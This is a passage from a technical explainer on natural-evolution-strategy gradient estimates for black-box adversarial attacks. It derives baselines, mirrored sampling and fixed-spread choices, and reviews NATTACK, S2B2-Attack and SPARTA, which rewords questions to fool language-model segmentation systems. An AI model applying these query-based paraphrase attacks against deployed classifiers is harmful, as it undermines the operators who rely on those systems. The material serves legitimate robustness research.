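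Because the draw was uneven, the four noise values average 0.15 instead of 0, which adds $0.15 \times 0.75 = 0.1125$ to the raw estimate. Subtracting the mean loss of 0.75 from each loss before computing the estimate removes this error and gives $-0.28$.

The effect gets worse when all the losses are large. If every loss were 10 higher, the slope would be the same, but the raw estimate would be $+1.33$ and the mean would move in the wrong direction. Subtracting the mean loss would still give an estimate of $-0.28$.

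### Baselines

A number subtracted from every loss in this way is a baseline. A fixed baseline $b$ doesn't change the estimate on average, because it adds a term whose expectation is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x)\right] = b\sum_x \nabla_\theta p_\theta(x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This argument assumes that the baseline doesn't depend on the samples. The mean loss does, because it includes each sample's own loss. Subtracting it shrinks the average estimate to $(n-1)/n$ of the true gradient. Dividing by $n - 1$ instead of $n$ corrects this exactly. In the example, the corrected estimate is $-1.12/3 = -0.37$. The correction is 33% with four samples and about 5% with 20. It changes the length of the step but not its direction, so an attacker who tunes the learning rate can ignore it.

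The mean loss isn't always the best baseline. *Collective is different* (2025), a study of self-organised patterning that uses the same estimator, derives the constant that minimises the total variance. For a Gaussian mean it is

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2\right]}$$

The best baseline is also an average loss, but it gives more weight to samples far from the mean. In the one-dimensional step example, the variance of a single-sample estimate is 2.62 with no baseline, 1.16 with the mean loss of 1.85 as the baseline, and 0.88 with the best baseline, 1.32. Most of the benefit comes from having any sensible baseline. The two baselines tend to get closer as the number of dimensions grows, because the noise vectors then have similar lengths. With 32 dimensions, $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$ typically varies by only about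 25% around its average.

### Standardised losses and ranks

*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019), an attack on image classifiers, subtracts the mean loss and then also divides by the standard deviation of the losses. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.304, so dividing by it changes the estimate from $-0.28$ to $-0.92$.

Dividing by one positive number doesn't change the direction of any single step, but it keeps steps from shrinking when the differences between losses are small and from growing very large when they are large. Li and colleagues found that this stabilised their attack and let them use a constant learning rate. Dolatabadi and colleagues copied the idea in AdvFlow.

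Standardising the losses works poorly when they hardly differ. If 19 of 20 latent vectors decode to the same text and the last decodes to a slightly worse one, standardisation turns the tiny difference into a full-sized step. If all 20 decode to the same text, the standard deviation is zero and the gradient cannot be estimated. An attack on text has to handle this case because nearby latent vectors can decode to the same sentence.

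Wierstra and colleagues discard even more information. They sort the samples and replace the losses with fixed weights that depend only on rank. For four samples, their formula gives the best sample a weight of 0.48, the second 0.02 and the other two $-0.25$ each. Multiplying these weights by the noise values in the example gives $+0.97$, again a move to the right. (The sign is positive because good samples now have the larger weights.)

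When the gradient estimate uses ranks, changing the loss has no effect as long as the samples stay in the same order. For a two-label classifier, the margin loss and the plain difference between the two probabilities rank texts identically while the classifier is still correct. An attacker who uses ranks therefore doesn't need to choose between them, even though their scales differ greatly when the classifier is nearly certain.

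### Mirrored sampling

A more direct way to deal with uneven draws is to prevent them. In mirrored (or antithetic) sampling, the attacker draws $n/2$ noise vectors and uses each one twice, once as $\varepsilon$ and once as $-\varepsilon$. The noise then averages exactly zero, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n/2}\left[f(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon_i) - f(\mu - \sigma\varepsilon_i)\right]\varepsilon_i$$

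Any constant in the loss cancels within each pair, so the attacker no longer needs a baseline. Curvature that is the same on both sides of the mean also cancels, and a baseline can't remove it.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) use mirrored sampling to attack image classifiers. They point out that the formula is a finite-difference estimate along random directions. *ZOO* raises and lowers one pixel value at a time and compares the two losses, while a mirrored pair changes every pixel value at once.

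Mirroring halves the number of different directions that a given number of queries can explore. If the loss is exactly linear, 20 mirrored samples provide no more information than 10 independent samples with a perfect baseline. Mirroring is more useful when the loss curves noticeably within the range of the noise, or when there are too few samples to estimate a baseline well.

### How accurate is the estimate?

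Mohamed and colleagues show that the variance of this kind of estimator can grow quickly with the number of dimensions. The variance calculation is short enough to do by hand for a Gaussian mean and a linear loss.

Suppose the loss is a constant plus $a \cdot \delta$, so that the true gradient is the vector $a$, and suppose that a baseline has removed the constant part. The estimate is then

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a \cdot \varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

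Its average is $a$. For one sample, the variance in the direction of $a$ is $2\lVert a \rVert^2$, and the variance in each of the other $d - 1$ directions is $\lVert a \rVert^2$. The total is $(d+1)\lVert a \rVert^2$, which averaging over $n$ samples divides by $n$. So the squared length of the estimate is on average

$$\lVert a \rVert^2\left(1 + \frac{d+1}{n}\right)$$

and only the 1 in the brackets comes from the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

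$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d+1)/n}}$$

A cosine of 1 means a perfect direction, and 0 means a direction that doesn't change the loss at all.

| Dimensions | $n = 20$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (OPTIMUS's apparent latent size) | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 768 (BERT's summary of a text) | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 3,072 (colour image of 32 by 32 pixels) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

For a linear loss, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients also shows how much a step along the estimate lowers the loss, as a fraction of what an equally long step along the true gradient would achieve. With 20 samples, this fraction is 61% in 32 dimensions but only 16% in 768. This is a strong reason to search a compact latent space, even though a compact vector reproduces the original text less accurately. The number of dimensions is the number of parameters in the mean, so a longer text doesn't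 make the direction harder to estimate unless the latent vector also grows.

Real losses are not linear, so the table is probably optimistic for text. If the step example is placed in a 32-dimensional space, where the loss jumps along one direction and does not change along the others, the cosine for 20 samples falls from 0.61 to about 0.46, even with the true mean loss as a baseline. This is because less than half of the variation in that loss is linear, and the rest acts as noise. Random decoding would add more noise.

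An attack, however, combines estimates from many iterations. If the gradient hardly changes from one iteration to the next, the random errors partly cancel while the components along the true gradient add up. Ten iterations with 20 samples each then move the mean in about the same direction as one estimate from 200 samples would. In 768 dimensions, this raises the cosine similarity with the true gradient from 0.16 to about 0.45.

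### The natural gradient

Wierstra and colleagues first proposed NES in 2008 and gave a full account in a 2014 journal article. They call the gradient above the plain or "vanilla" gradient. In their version, the attacker would instead follow a corrected form of it, which explains the word "natural".

The plain gradient is the direction that improves $J$ fastest for a given change in the parameters. But equal changes in the parameters can have very different effects on the distribution. Raising a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.55 hardly changes the samples, while raising another word's probability from 0.01 to 0.06 makes that word six times as common. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions is 0.005 for the first change and 0.059 for the second.

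The natural gradient is the direction that improves $J$ fastest for a given KL divergence between the old and new distributions. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, this divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, where

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x)^\top\right]$$

is the Fisher information matrix. The solution is to multiply the plain gradient by the inverse of this matrix:

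$$\tilde\nabla_\theta J = F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta J$$

For the mean of a Gaussian with spread $\sigma$ in every direction, the score is $\varepsilon/\sigma$, so $F = I/\sigma^2$ and the natural gradient is

$$\tilde\nabla_\mu J = \sigma^2\,\nabla_\mu J = \sigma\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]$$

If the spread $\sigma$ is fixed, the natural gradient is the plain gradient multiplied by $\sigma^2$. The two point in the same direction, and the learning rate can absorb the factor. With $\sigma = 1$, they are identical. The difference matters more when the attack also learns the spread, because plain updates become unstable as the spread shrinks.

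Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that papers on adversarial attacks generally say "NES" when they mean the plain gradient. This loose naming is harmless for attacks that only move a Gaussian mean, but it would matter for an attack that adjusts a table of token probabilities, where $F$ differs from one entry to another.

### Two uses in image attacks

Before anyone used NES for sentence-level attacks, researchers had applied it to image classifiers in two ways.

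Ilyas and colleagues use natural evolution strategies to estimate the gradient at one image. They centre the Gaussian on the current image, query the classifier on noisy copies of it, and combine the results into an estimate. Then they change every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the estimate, and clip the result so that no value differs from the original by more than a set limit. They use the noisy copies only to estimate the gradient, and the adversarial example is the image at the centre.

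They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the Inception V3 classifier. The attack had to make the classifier output a particular wrong label chosen at random, which is harder than producing just any wrong label. It succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of what *ZOO*'s method would need for one full gradient of a 299-by-299 image. The individual gradient estimates must have been rough, because even if all 11,550 queries had gone into one mirrored estimate, the linear formula gives a cosine with the true gradient of only about 0.15. Evidently an attack on an undefended image classifier can succeed with inaccurate gradient estimates.

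In *NATTACK*, Li and colleagues use NES to learn a distribution. The attack minimises the expected loss itself, returns the mean of a Gaussian, and then draws samples until the classifier misclassifies one. They argue that estimating the gradient at a point works badly when the classifier's output is jagged, as it is for some defended models, but that the expected loss is smooth even then.

This contrast is a little overstated, because both attacks use the same formula. An average over noisy copies always estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss, whatever the attacker intends to do with it. In practice, the attacks differ in which images they send to the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues query noisy images that may lie outside the permitted range, and clip only after taking a step. *NATTACK* converts each Gaussian sample into a valid image and clips it to the permitted range before querying,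 so every query is a legitimate candidate.

Li and colleagues started with the earlier attack and added their changes one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They tested the changes on two defended classifiers of small CIFAR-10 images. THERM-ADV combines a coarse, stepped encoding of the pixel values with training on adversarial examples, and SAP randomly switches off parts of the network.

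| Version | Success on THERM-ADV | Success on SAP |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by Ilyas and colleagues | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| + clipping inside the loss | 54.7% | 97.7% |
| + change of variables | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| + standardised losses | 90.9% | 100% |
| Full *NATTACK* | 91.2% | 100% |

The change of variables made the largest difference on THERM-ADV. It passes each Gaussian value through a tanh function, which maps any real number into the range of valid pixel values. Since the changes are cumulative, each one's contribution might differ in another order. The results for SAP are too close to 100% to separate their effects clearly.

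*NATTACK* used a population of 300 and up to 600 iterations by default, for a maximum of 180,000 queries per image. Dolatabadi and colleagues later tested it with a population of 20 and a limit of 10,000 queries. It succeeded on every image against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, usually within 200 queries, although the linear formula gives a cosine of 0.08 for that setting. On three classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, its success rate was between 37% and 39%. These experiments date from 2018 to 2020, so they are not useful as estimates of how robust current image classifiers are.

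Like *NATTACK*, Moraffah and Liu's attack learns the mean of a Gaussian. The decoder replaces the change of variables and ensures that every query is a real text. The other approach would be of little use here. If the decoder always returns the same text for the same latent vector, the true gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere in the latent space.

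## Why the spread can be fixed and only the mean learned

A Gaussian search distribution has a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and an attack could learn both. Moraffah and Liu introduce both as parameters to learn from the classifier's output, but then treat $\sigma$ as a setting "for simplicity" and use $\sigma^2 = 1$ throughout. In *NATTACK*, Li and colleagues also start with both unknown, but they choose the spread by grid search (trying a list of values and keeping the best) and use NES only for the mean. They use the same value, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, for all 15 of their image classifiers. For images that were harder to attack, they changed the learning rate and the population size but not the spread. They also trained a network to suggest a starting mean for each image.

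Neither paper proves that fixing the spread is the best choice. There are good reasons to fix it, but they give much weaker support for any particular value.

### The direction of the mean's update

The natural gradient uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix. If that matrix had entries linking the mean to the spread, learning the spread as well would change the mean's update, so fixing the spread could distort how the mean moves.

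For a Gaussian with the same spread in all $d$ directions, these entries are zero. Apart from a constant, the log-density of a displacement $\delta = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ is $-d \ln\sigma - \lVert\delta - \mu\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. Differentiating gives a score of $\varepsilon/\sigma$ for the mean and $(\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 - d)/\sigma$ for the spread. The entry that links coordinate $i$ of the mean to the spread is therefore

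$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\left(\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 - d\right)\right] = 0$$

because every $\varepsilon$ has an equally likely mirror image $-\varepsilon$ with the same length and the opposite $\varepsilon_i$. The whole matrix is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} I/\sigma^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2d/\sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its inverse simply inverts each block. The natural gradient for the mean is $\sigma^2\,\nabla_\mu J$ whether or not the attacker also learns the spread, so fixing $\sigma$ only rescales the step.

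This argument applies to one step at a time. The gradient $\nabla_\mu J$ depends on $\sigma$, because the spread affects which texts the attacker samples. A different spread would move the mean along a different path, and the Fisher matrix can't be used to tell which path is better.

### A stepped loss

The earlier one-dimensional step example shows how much the value matters. With a loss of 1 below a boundary $c$ and 0 above it, the expected loss is $J = \Phi\big((c-\mu)/\sigma\big)$, with slopes

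$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \sigma} = -\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The table puts the mean 2 units short of the boundary. Its last column gives the chance that 20 samples all have the same loss, in which case the attacker learns nothing from them.

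| $\sigma$ | Samples past the boundary | Slope in $\mu$ | Slope in $\sigma$ | No information from 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | −0.0003 | −0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 2.3% | −0.054 | −0.108 | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | −0.121 | −0.121 | 3% |
| 10 | 42% | −0.039 | −0.008 | about 0% |

The slope in $\mu$ is steepest when $\sigma$ equals the distance to the boundary, which is 2 here. When $\sigma$ is a quarter of that distance, the slope is too close to zero to guide the search.

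The table makes the widest spread look slightly worse than it is. Its slope is shallow, but a larger learning rate can make up for that, and the noise in the estimate also shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. The accuracy of the direction depends on how strongly the loss correlates with the sampled noise. The magnitude of this correlation rises across the four spreads, from 0.02 to 0.36, 0.66 and 0.79. A very wide spread has no drawback in this example because the loss doesn't measure meaning. With real text, samples that far from the original would mostly be about something else.

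The slope in $\sigma$ changes sign at the boundary. While the mean is short of it, a wider distribution puts more samples on the far side, so gradient descent increases $\sigma$. Once the mean has crossed, a wider distribution puts more samples back on the wrong side, so gradient descent reduces $\sigma$. If the attacker follows the plain gradient in very small steps, the two slopes keep

$$(c-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

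constant. Starting 2 units short with $\sigma = 1$, the spread grows to $\sqrt{5} = 2.24$ as the mean reaches the boundary. It is back to 1 when the mean is 2 units past and then shrinks towards zero. This is sensible behaviour, and it is the best argument for learning the spread: the distribution searches widely until it finds the region it needs, and then concentrates there.

With the natural gradient, the constant quantity is $(c-\mu)^2 + 2d\sigma^2$ instead. The spread peaks at 1.73 in one dimension, but at only 1.03 in 32 dimensions when the boundary still depends on one direction. Changing a shared spread alters the distribution in all 32 directions, but only one of them affects the loss, so the natural gradient hardly changes the spread. For this loss, an attacker who follows the natural gradient in a 32-dimensional latent space loses very little by fixing $\sigma$ at 1.

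### Collapse to a single text

A wide distribution is more likely to do worse than a narrow one when the loss has more than one step. No average over a distribution can be lower than the lowest loss in it, so a distribution concentrated on the single best text always does at least as well as a wide one. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) make this point about images in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. They train classifiers against distributions of adversarial images, and note that the worst-case distribution would shrink to one image if nothing prevented it.

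The distribution can collapse too early, onto a text that the classifier still gets right. Collapsing onto a misclassified text would be fine for an attacker. Suppose a latent value between 1 and 2 decodes to a text with loss 0.20, a value above 4 decodes to a misclassified text with loss 0, and everything else has loss 2.20. With the mean at 1.5 and $\sigma = 1$, the expected loss is 1.42 and its slope in $\sigma$ is $+0.61$, so gradient descent narrows the distribution. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the expected loss drops to 0.20, which looks like progress even though the attack has settled on a correctly classified text.

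If $\sigma$ stays at 1, each sample has a 0.6% chance of landing above 4. An attacker who checks 1,000 samples should see about six successes even if the mean never moves. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a successful text is more than ten standard deviations from the mean.

Dong and colleagues learn a mean and a separate spread for every pixel value, and prevent collapse by rewarding the entropy of the distribution. For a Gaussian with one shared spread, entropy is $d\ln\sigma$ plus a constant. In an attack that minimises its loss, the equivalent objective would be

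$$J(\mu, \sigma) - \lambda\, d \ln \sigma$$

which goes to infinity as $\sigma$ goes to zero. The adversarial images that they sampled from their learned distributions were 1.95 apart on average, compared with 1.56 for a standard gradient attack with random restarts, and the two methods were about equally strong. This extra variety is valuable for training a classifier, which was their purpose.

Fixing $\sigma$ has a similar effect and needs one fewer setting. The entropy of the latent Gaussian is then constant, so rewarding it would change nothing, although the attacker has to choose $\sigma$ instead of $\lambda$. The decoded texts still might not vary, because the whole Gaussian may lie in a region that decodes to one sentence.

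### The spread is harder to estimate

The score for the spread $\sigma$ is $(\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 - d)/\sigma$, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}/\sigma$. The score for each coordinate of the mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sigma$. In 32 dimensions, the standard deviation is therefore eight times as large for the spread as for a coordinate of the mean.

That comparison isn't enough on its own, because the slope in $\sigma$ may also be larger. If widening the distribution changes the loss in every direction, the effects add up and can exceed the noise. But in the stepped example, all 32 directions add noise and only one contributes to the slope. With 20 samples, $\sigma = 1$ and the true mean loss as a baseline, the estimated slope is $-0.054$ in $\mu$, with a standard error of 0.078, and $-0.108$ in $\sigma$, with a standard error of 0.31. The error is 1.4 times the size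 of the slope for the mean and 2.9 times for the spread, so neither estimate is reliable on its own, and the one for the spread is about half as reliable.

Errors in the spread also do more damage, because the size of every later update depends on it. Wierstra and colleagues show this by minimising $f(z) = z^2$, using plain gradients to update both the mean and the spread. The mean moves to the optimum, the spread shrinks to locate it more precisely, and the next update then throws the mean far away, because a typical update is proportional to $1/\sigma$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\sigma = 0.01$, a sample one standard deviation from the mean with a loss of 1 moves the mean by one unit, or a hundred times the spread. Even with a small learning rate and ten samples per iteration, the median of their 1,000 runs failed to locate the optimum precisely.

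A known bound on smoothness leads to the same conclusion. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites the result that Gaussian smoothing makes the objective $2/\sigma^2$-smooth, even when the original reward jumps between right and wrong. Moving the mean by a small distance therefore changes the gradient by at most $2/\sigma^2$ times that distance. This limit is 2 for $\sigma = 1$ and 200 for $\sigma = 0.1$. It is a worst case, but the true maximum in the stepped example, about $0.24/\sigma^2$, depends on $\sigma$ in the same way. Fixing the spread keeps the bound constant, so a learning rate that works at the start is likely to keep working.

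The natural gradient removes the instability, so an attacker willing to use the full method needs a different reason to fix the spread. A better reason is that attackers don't need the precision a shrinking spread provides. Designers of general optimisers want to locate an optimum very precisely, and Wierstra and colleagues require an error below $10^{-8}$ in their tests. A fixed spread can't achieve that. On a 32-dimensional bowl $f(z) = \lVert z\rVert^2$ with $\sigma = 1$, the average loss can't fall below 32, however good the mean is. But the margin loss is zero for every misclassified text, and the attacker can stop at the first one.

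### How wide should the fixed spread be?

The autoencoder's prior has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, which gives a rough scale for the spread. With a spread of 0.001, the samples would probably all decode to the same text, and with a spread of 100, they would fall outside the region where the decoder was trained. This makes $\sigma = 1$ a natural first guess.

However, the prior describes how widely all texts are spread, and an attacker needs to know how widely the rewordings of one text are spread. The encoder's Gaussian for that text is a closer guide. If the encoded texts as a whole match the prior, OPTIMUS's KL divergence of about 0.5 per dimension corresponds to a standard deviation of $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$. Decoding with noise much narrower than that should mostly return the original text, at least if it is short enough to reconstruct. A spread of 1 is about 1.6 times as wide,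 so it is a plausible setting for finding rewordings.

In 32 dimensions, a Gaussian sample with $\sigma = 1$ has a length of about 5.7, give or take 0.7, so almost no samples are close to the mean. Choosing $\sigma$ therefore amounts to choosing a distance, and a single value does not test both small and large changes. If the original vector is a typical draw from the prior, adding this noise gives a vector of length about 8, while nearly all vectors in training were shorter than 7.1.

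The same spread in SONAR's 768-dimensional space would produce noise of length 28, so the attacker would have to reduce $\sigma$ to 0.2 to keep the length at 5.7. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves a related result for very large models. The estimated update converges to the ordinary derivative if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$, so that the total length of the noise goes to zero. A text attack can't use such small noise, because the noise must be long enough to reach other texts.

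If the fixed spread is too small, all the samples decode to the same text, so their losses are equal and can't be standardised. Using ranks doesn't help, because ties are broken arbitrarily and the mean moves at random. If the spread is too large, the samples lose the original text's meaning. Moraffah and Liu penalise dissimilar texts, but in their attack the penalty can only move the mean, not narrow the distribution. Even with the best possible mean, the noise limits how similar the samples can be to the original.

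Recent work on language models suggests that bad samples aren't necessarily a reason to shrink the spread. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tune language models with an evolution strategy that closely resembles NES with a fixed spread. They add Gaussian noise to the model's weights, score each noisy copy on a task, standardise the scores and use them to update the weights. In one experiment they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 800 small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 noisy copies per iteration and $\sigma = 0.001$. Partway through training, almost every copy was worse than the current model, yet the model kept improving.

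When Dailey and colleagues reduced $\sigma$ to 0.00025 or 0.0001, some copies beat the current model, but the training made much less progress. They attribute this to noise in the evaluations, which hides small differences. They also tested 300 random directions at several distances each. Scores at large and small distances were mostly positively correlated, so a copy that is worse than the current model can still lie in a good direction. Their explanation is that in a high-dimensional space all the noise vectors have nearly the same length. If being that far away lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, the attacker, or here the trainer, removes that effect by subtracting the mean score.

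By the same reasoning, a wide spread could make every sampled text less similar to the original without ruining the direction of the mean's update. But this only helps an attacker who uses the decoded mean as the final text. Dailey and colleagues similarly keep the model at the centre and discard the noisy copies. Moraffah and Liu draw their final texts from the learned distribution, so their output contains the noise.

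*Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026) also compares fixed spreads, using a language model with LoRA modules, which are small sets of added trainable weights. Starting from an already trained system, an evolution strategy increased the loss at every spread tested, and the increase was larger at smaller spreads. Averaged over five runs, it was 0.24 at $\sigma = 0.001$, 0.36 at 0.0005, 0.46 at 0.0001 and 0.47 at 0.00001. Ordinary gradient descent lowered the loss by 0.18. The paper suggests that rank-based updates at a small spread move the model away from its starting point without enough signal to find a better one.

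Both experiments perturb a model's weights rather than a text's latent vector, so their spread values don't transfer. They are evidence against assuming that a smaller spread is always safer, but they compare fixed spreads only with other fixed spreads, so they don't show whether adapting the spread would have worked better.

### One value for every text and direction

In the stepped example, the best spread for following the slope was the distance to the boundary, which varies between reviews. A review that the classifier scores 0.55 for positive may need only a small change, while one scored 0.999 may need a much larger one. The distance also depends on the classifier. Zhao and colleagues had to move about twice as far in latent space to fool their strongest classifier as their weakest. A spread chosen by grid search is a compromise between these cases.

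Longer texts may need different treatment from shorter ones. Zinkovich and colleagues found that groups of paraphrases in SONAR's latent space became harder to separate as sentences got longer. The same amount of noise is therefore more likely to move a long sentence into a group with a different meaning.

Directions in the latent space also differ in how they affect the text. In 790 queries, Zinkovich and colleagues found one coordinate of SONAR's vectors whose correlation with text length was $-0.96$. For 100 randomly chosen coordinates, the absolute correlation averaged 0.20. A shared spread applies the same amount of noise to every coordinate, even though noise in that one changes the length of the output and the same noise elsewhere may change a word or two.

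An attacker could learn a separate spread for each coordinate, but optimizing the expected loss would tend to widen the distribution in whichever direction leads to misclassified texts. This would make the attack more likely to change a review's actual sentiment. A fixed spread prevents this widening, although the mean may still move in that direction.

The search could also use a distribution that covers several distances at once. Wierstra and colleagues discuss the Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails occasionally produce samples very far from the centre, and report that it can help on losses with many local minima. They recommend it mainly for a search that keeps a single current point and jumps whenever a new sample is better. In a search that averages over a population, the other samples would dilute the effect of a single good one.

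### Full NES and CMA-ES

Wierstra and colleagues' simplest way to learn the spread, separable NES, gives each coordinate its own $\sigma$. It uses the same rank-based weights $u_k$ as for the mean, and updates each coordinate by

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta_\sigma}{2}\sum_k u_k\left(\varepsilon_k^2 - 1\right)\right)$$

where $\eta_\sigma$ is the learning rate for the spread. The exponential keeps $\sigma$ positive. A coordinate's spread grows if the good samples tend to lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, and shrinks if they lie closer.

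The four samples from the earlier one-dimensional estimate illustrate this. Their noise values, from the best sample to the worst, are 1.2, 0.9, $-0.5$ and $-1.0$, and their weights are 0.48, 0.02, $-0.25$ and $-0.25$. The sum is

$$0.48 \times 0.44 - 0.02 \times 0.19 + 0.25 \times 0.75 - 0.25 \times 0 = 0.39$$

With the default learning rate of 0.6 for one dimension, the spread grows by about 13%. Most of the growth comes from the best sample, which was further from the centre than a typical sample, and from a poor one that was close to it. Four samples are little evidence for either pattern, and a second draw could easily reverse the update.

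Exponential NES, the full version, also learns how the coordinates vary together, so the distribution can stretch along any direction, not just the coordinate axes. In 32 dimensions, it has to learn 528 numbers for the shape and scale in addition to the 32 for the mean. In SONAR's 768 dimensions, the shape and scale alone would require 295,296.

The best-known method of this kind is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, which Hansen and Ostermeier described in 2001. It represents the covariance as $\sigma^2 C$, where $C$ gives the shape of the distribution and $\sigma$ is an overall step size that can change faster than the shape. It also keeps running records of recent steps, called evolution paths, to average out some of the randomness of small populations. Hansen and Ostermeier designed its updates as separate heuristics, but Akimoto and colleagues later showed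 that the method approximately follows a natural gradient. Wierstra and colleagues therefore consider it arguably part of the NES family.

Both CMA-ES and exponential NES learn the covariance more slowly than the mean. As Wierstra and colleagues explain, a sample of a given size gives more reliable estimates of the $d$ numbers in the mean than of the roughly $d^2$ numbers in the covariance. By default, exponential NES in 32 dimensions uses a learning rate of 1 for the mean and about 0.02 for the spread and shape. Separable NES, which has fewer numbers to estimate, uses about 0.23 for the spread. Fixing the spread is the limiting case, in which its learning rate is zero.

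The case for fixing the spread and learning only the mean is stronger when queries are scarce. On a standard set of test functions, exponential NES was among the best available methods once it could make more than 100 evaluations per dimension. In a 32-dimensional latent space, this would be 3,200 queries for one text, while Moraffah and Liu allow at most 1,000. The comparison is rough because the test functions require far more precision than an attack does, but a limit of 1,000 queries still leaves little room to learn hundreds of extra parameters.

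On the same functions, a restarting version of CMA-ES was significantly better than an improved exponential NES on 18 and significantly worse on 6. Both methods adapt the full covariance, so the comparison doesn't help decide whether to fix it. In another, more relevant experiment, Wierstra and colleagues trained small neural networks, with up to 1,120 weights, to balance two poles on a moving cart. As the number of weights grew, separable NES needed fewer evaluations than the full version, so for that problem, at least, a more flexible distribution wasn't worth the extra evaluations it took to learn.

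### SPARTA

SPARTA is a useful test case because it nominally learns the spread in a text autoencoder's latent space. Zinkovich and colleagues use it to attack image segmentation models rather than text classifiers. These models receive an image and an indirect question, such as what a girl in the picture might be using to eat her dessert, and mark the pixels that answer it. The attack rewords the question so that the model marks the wrong area. Its reward is the negative of the overlap between the marked area and the correct one, measured as the size of their intersection divided by that of their union.

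The search starts with a Gaussian centred on the question's SONAR vector, with a separate spread for each of the 768 coordinates. In each of 100 iterations, it draws 32 vectors, decodes them into questions, submits the questions and computes the rewards. It then updates the mean and the spreads with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. PPO uses the same score-function idea as NES, but weights each sample by the ratio of its density under the new Gaussian to its density under the old one. PPO clips this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive for larger changes. A second network estimates the expected reward, which serves as the baseline.

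The attack also subtracts a penalty proportional to $\lVert\mu - z_0\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the mean and the original vector. This penalty applies only to the mean, so nothing in the objective directly discourages a wide spread. However, after each iteration SPARTA saves the text decoded from the mean, without the noise that guides the search.

Zinkovich and colleagues tested six versions of three models on 300 questions from each of two datasets. They measured the share of questions for which the attack found a valid paraphrase that reduced the overlap by at least a given percentage, then averaged this share over all percentages. The table compares SPARTA with the strongest of three other attacks: the white-box attack GBDA; a single paraphrase from the language model Qwen3; and PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises the question in response to the score.

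| Attacked model | LLMSeg-40k: SPARTA | LLMSeg-40k: best other | ReasonSeg: SPARTA | ReasonSeg: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, 7B | 26.6 | 13.5 | 25.8 | 14.6 |
| LISA-explanatory, 7B | 24.6 | 16.1 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| LISA, 13B | 23.2 | 11.0 | 16.3 | 13.3 |
| LISA-explanatory, 13B | 25.0 | 11.4 | 17.5 | 11.3 |
| LISA++, 7B | 16.2 | 10.7 | 15.4 | 21.1 |
| GSVA, 13B | 27.9 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 15.1 |

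SPARTA outperformed PAIR in ten of the twelve comparisons, by an average of 84% on LLMSeg-40k and 29% on ReasonSeg. PAIR did slightly better against one model on ReasonSeg and clearly better against another. However, SPARTA could submit 3,200 sampled questions for each original, while PAIR made only ten revisions.

These results are good evidence that searching a latent space works, but not that learning the spread helps. Zinkovich and colleagues report no run with a fixed spread, and they don't state the spread's starting value. Their settings also suggest that SPARTA came close to fixing the spread and learning only the mean. SPARTA computes each spread as $\ln(1 + e^{\lambda})$ and learns $\lambda$. The learning rate was 50 times lower for $\lambda$ (0.00001) than for the mean (0.0005). The optimiser, Adam, typically changes a number by no more than about its learning rate in one update,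 and increasing $\lambda$ by 0.01 increases the spread by at most about 1%. With one update per iteration, as in the published algorithm, 100 iterations could therefore change a spread by about 0.1%. The settings also include 100 PPO epochs, and if each iteration made 100 updates, the limit would be about 10%.

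## The attack on text classifiers and what its experiments show

SPARTA hardly changes its spread during a search, and Moraffah and Liu's S2B2-Attack ("Score-based Sentence-level BlackBox Attack") doesn't change it at all. They published the attack in March 2024 in the *Findings* of EACL, a European computational linguistics conference. It appears to be the only published attack that uses NES to rephrase whole texts to fool a text classifier, so nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from one set of experiments.

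### The algorithm

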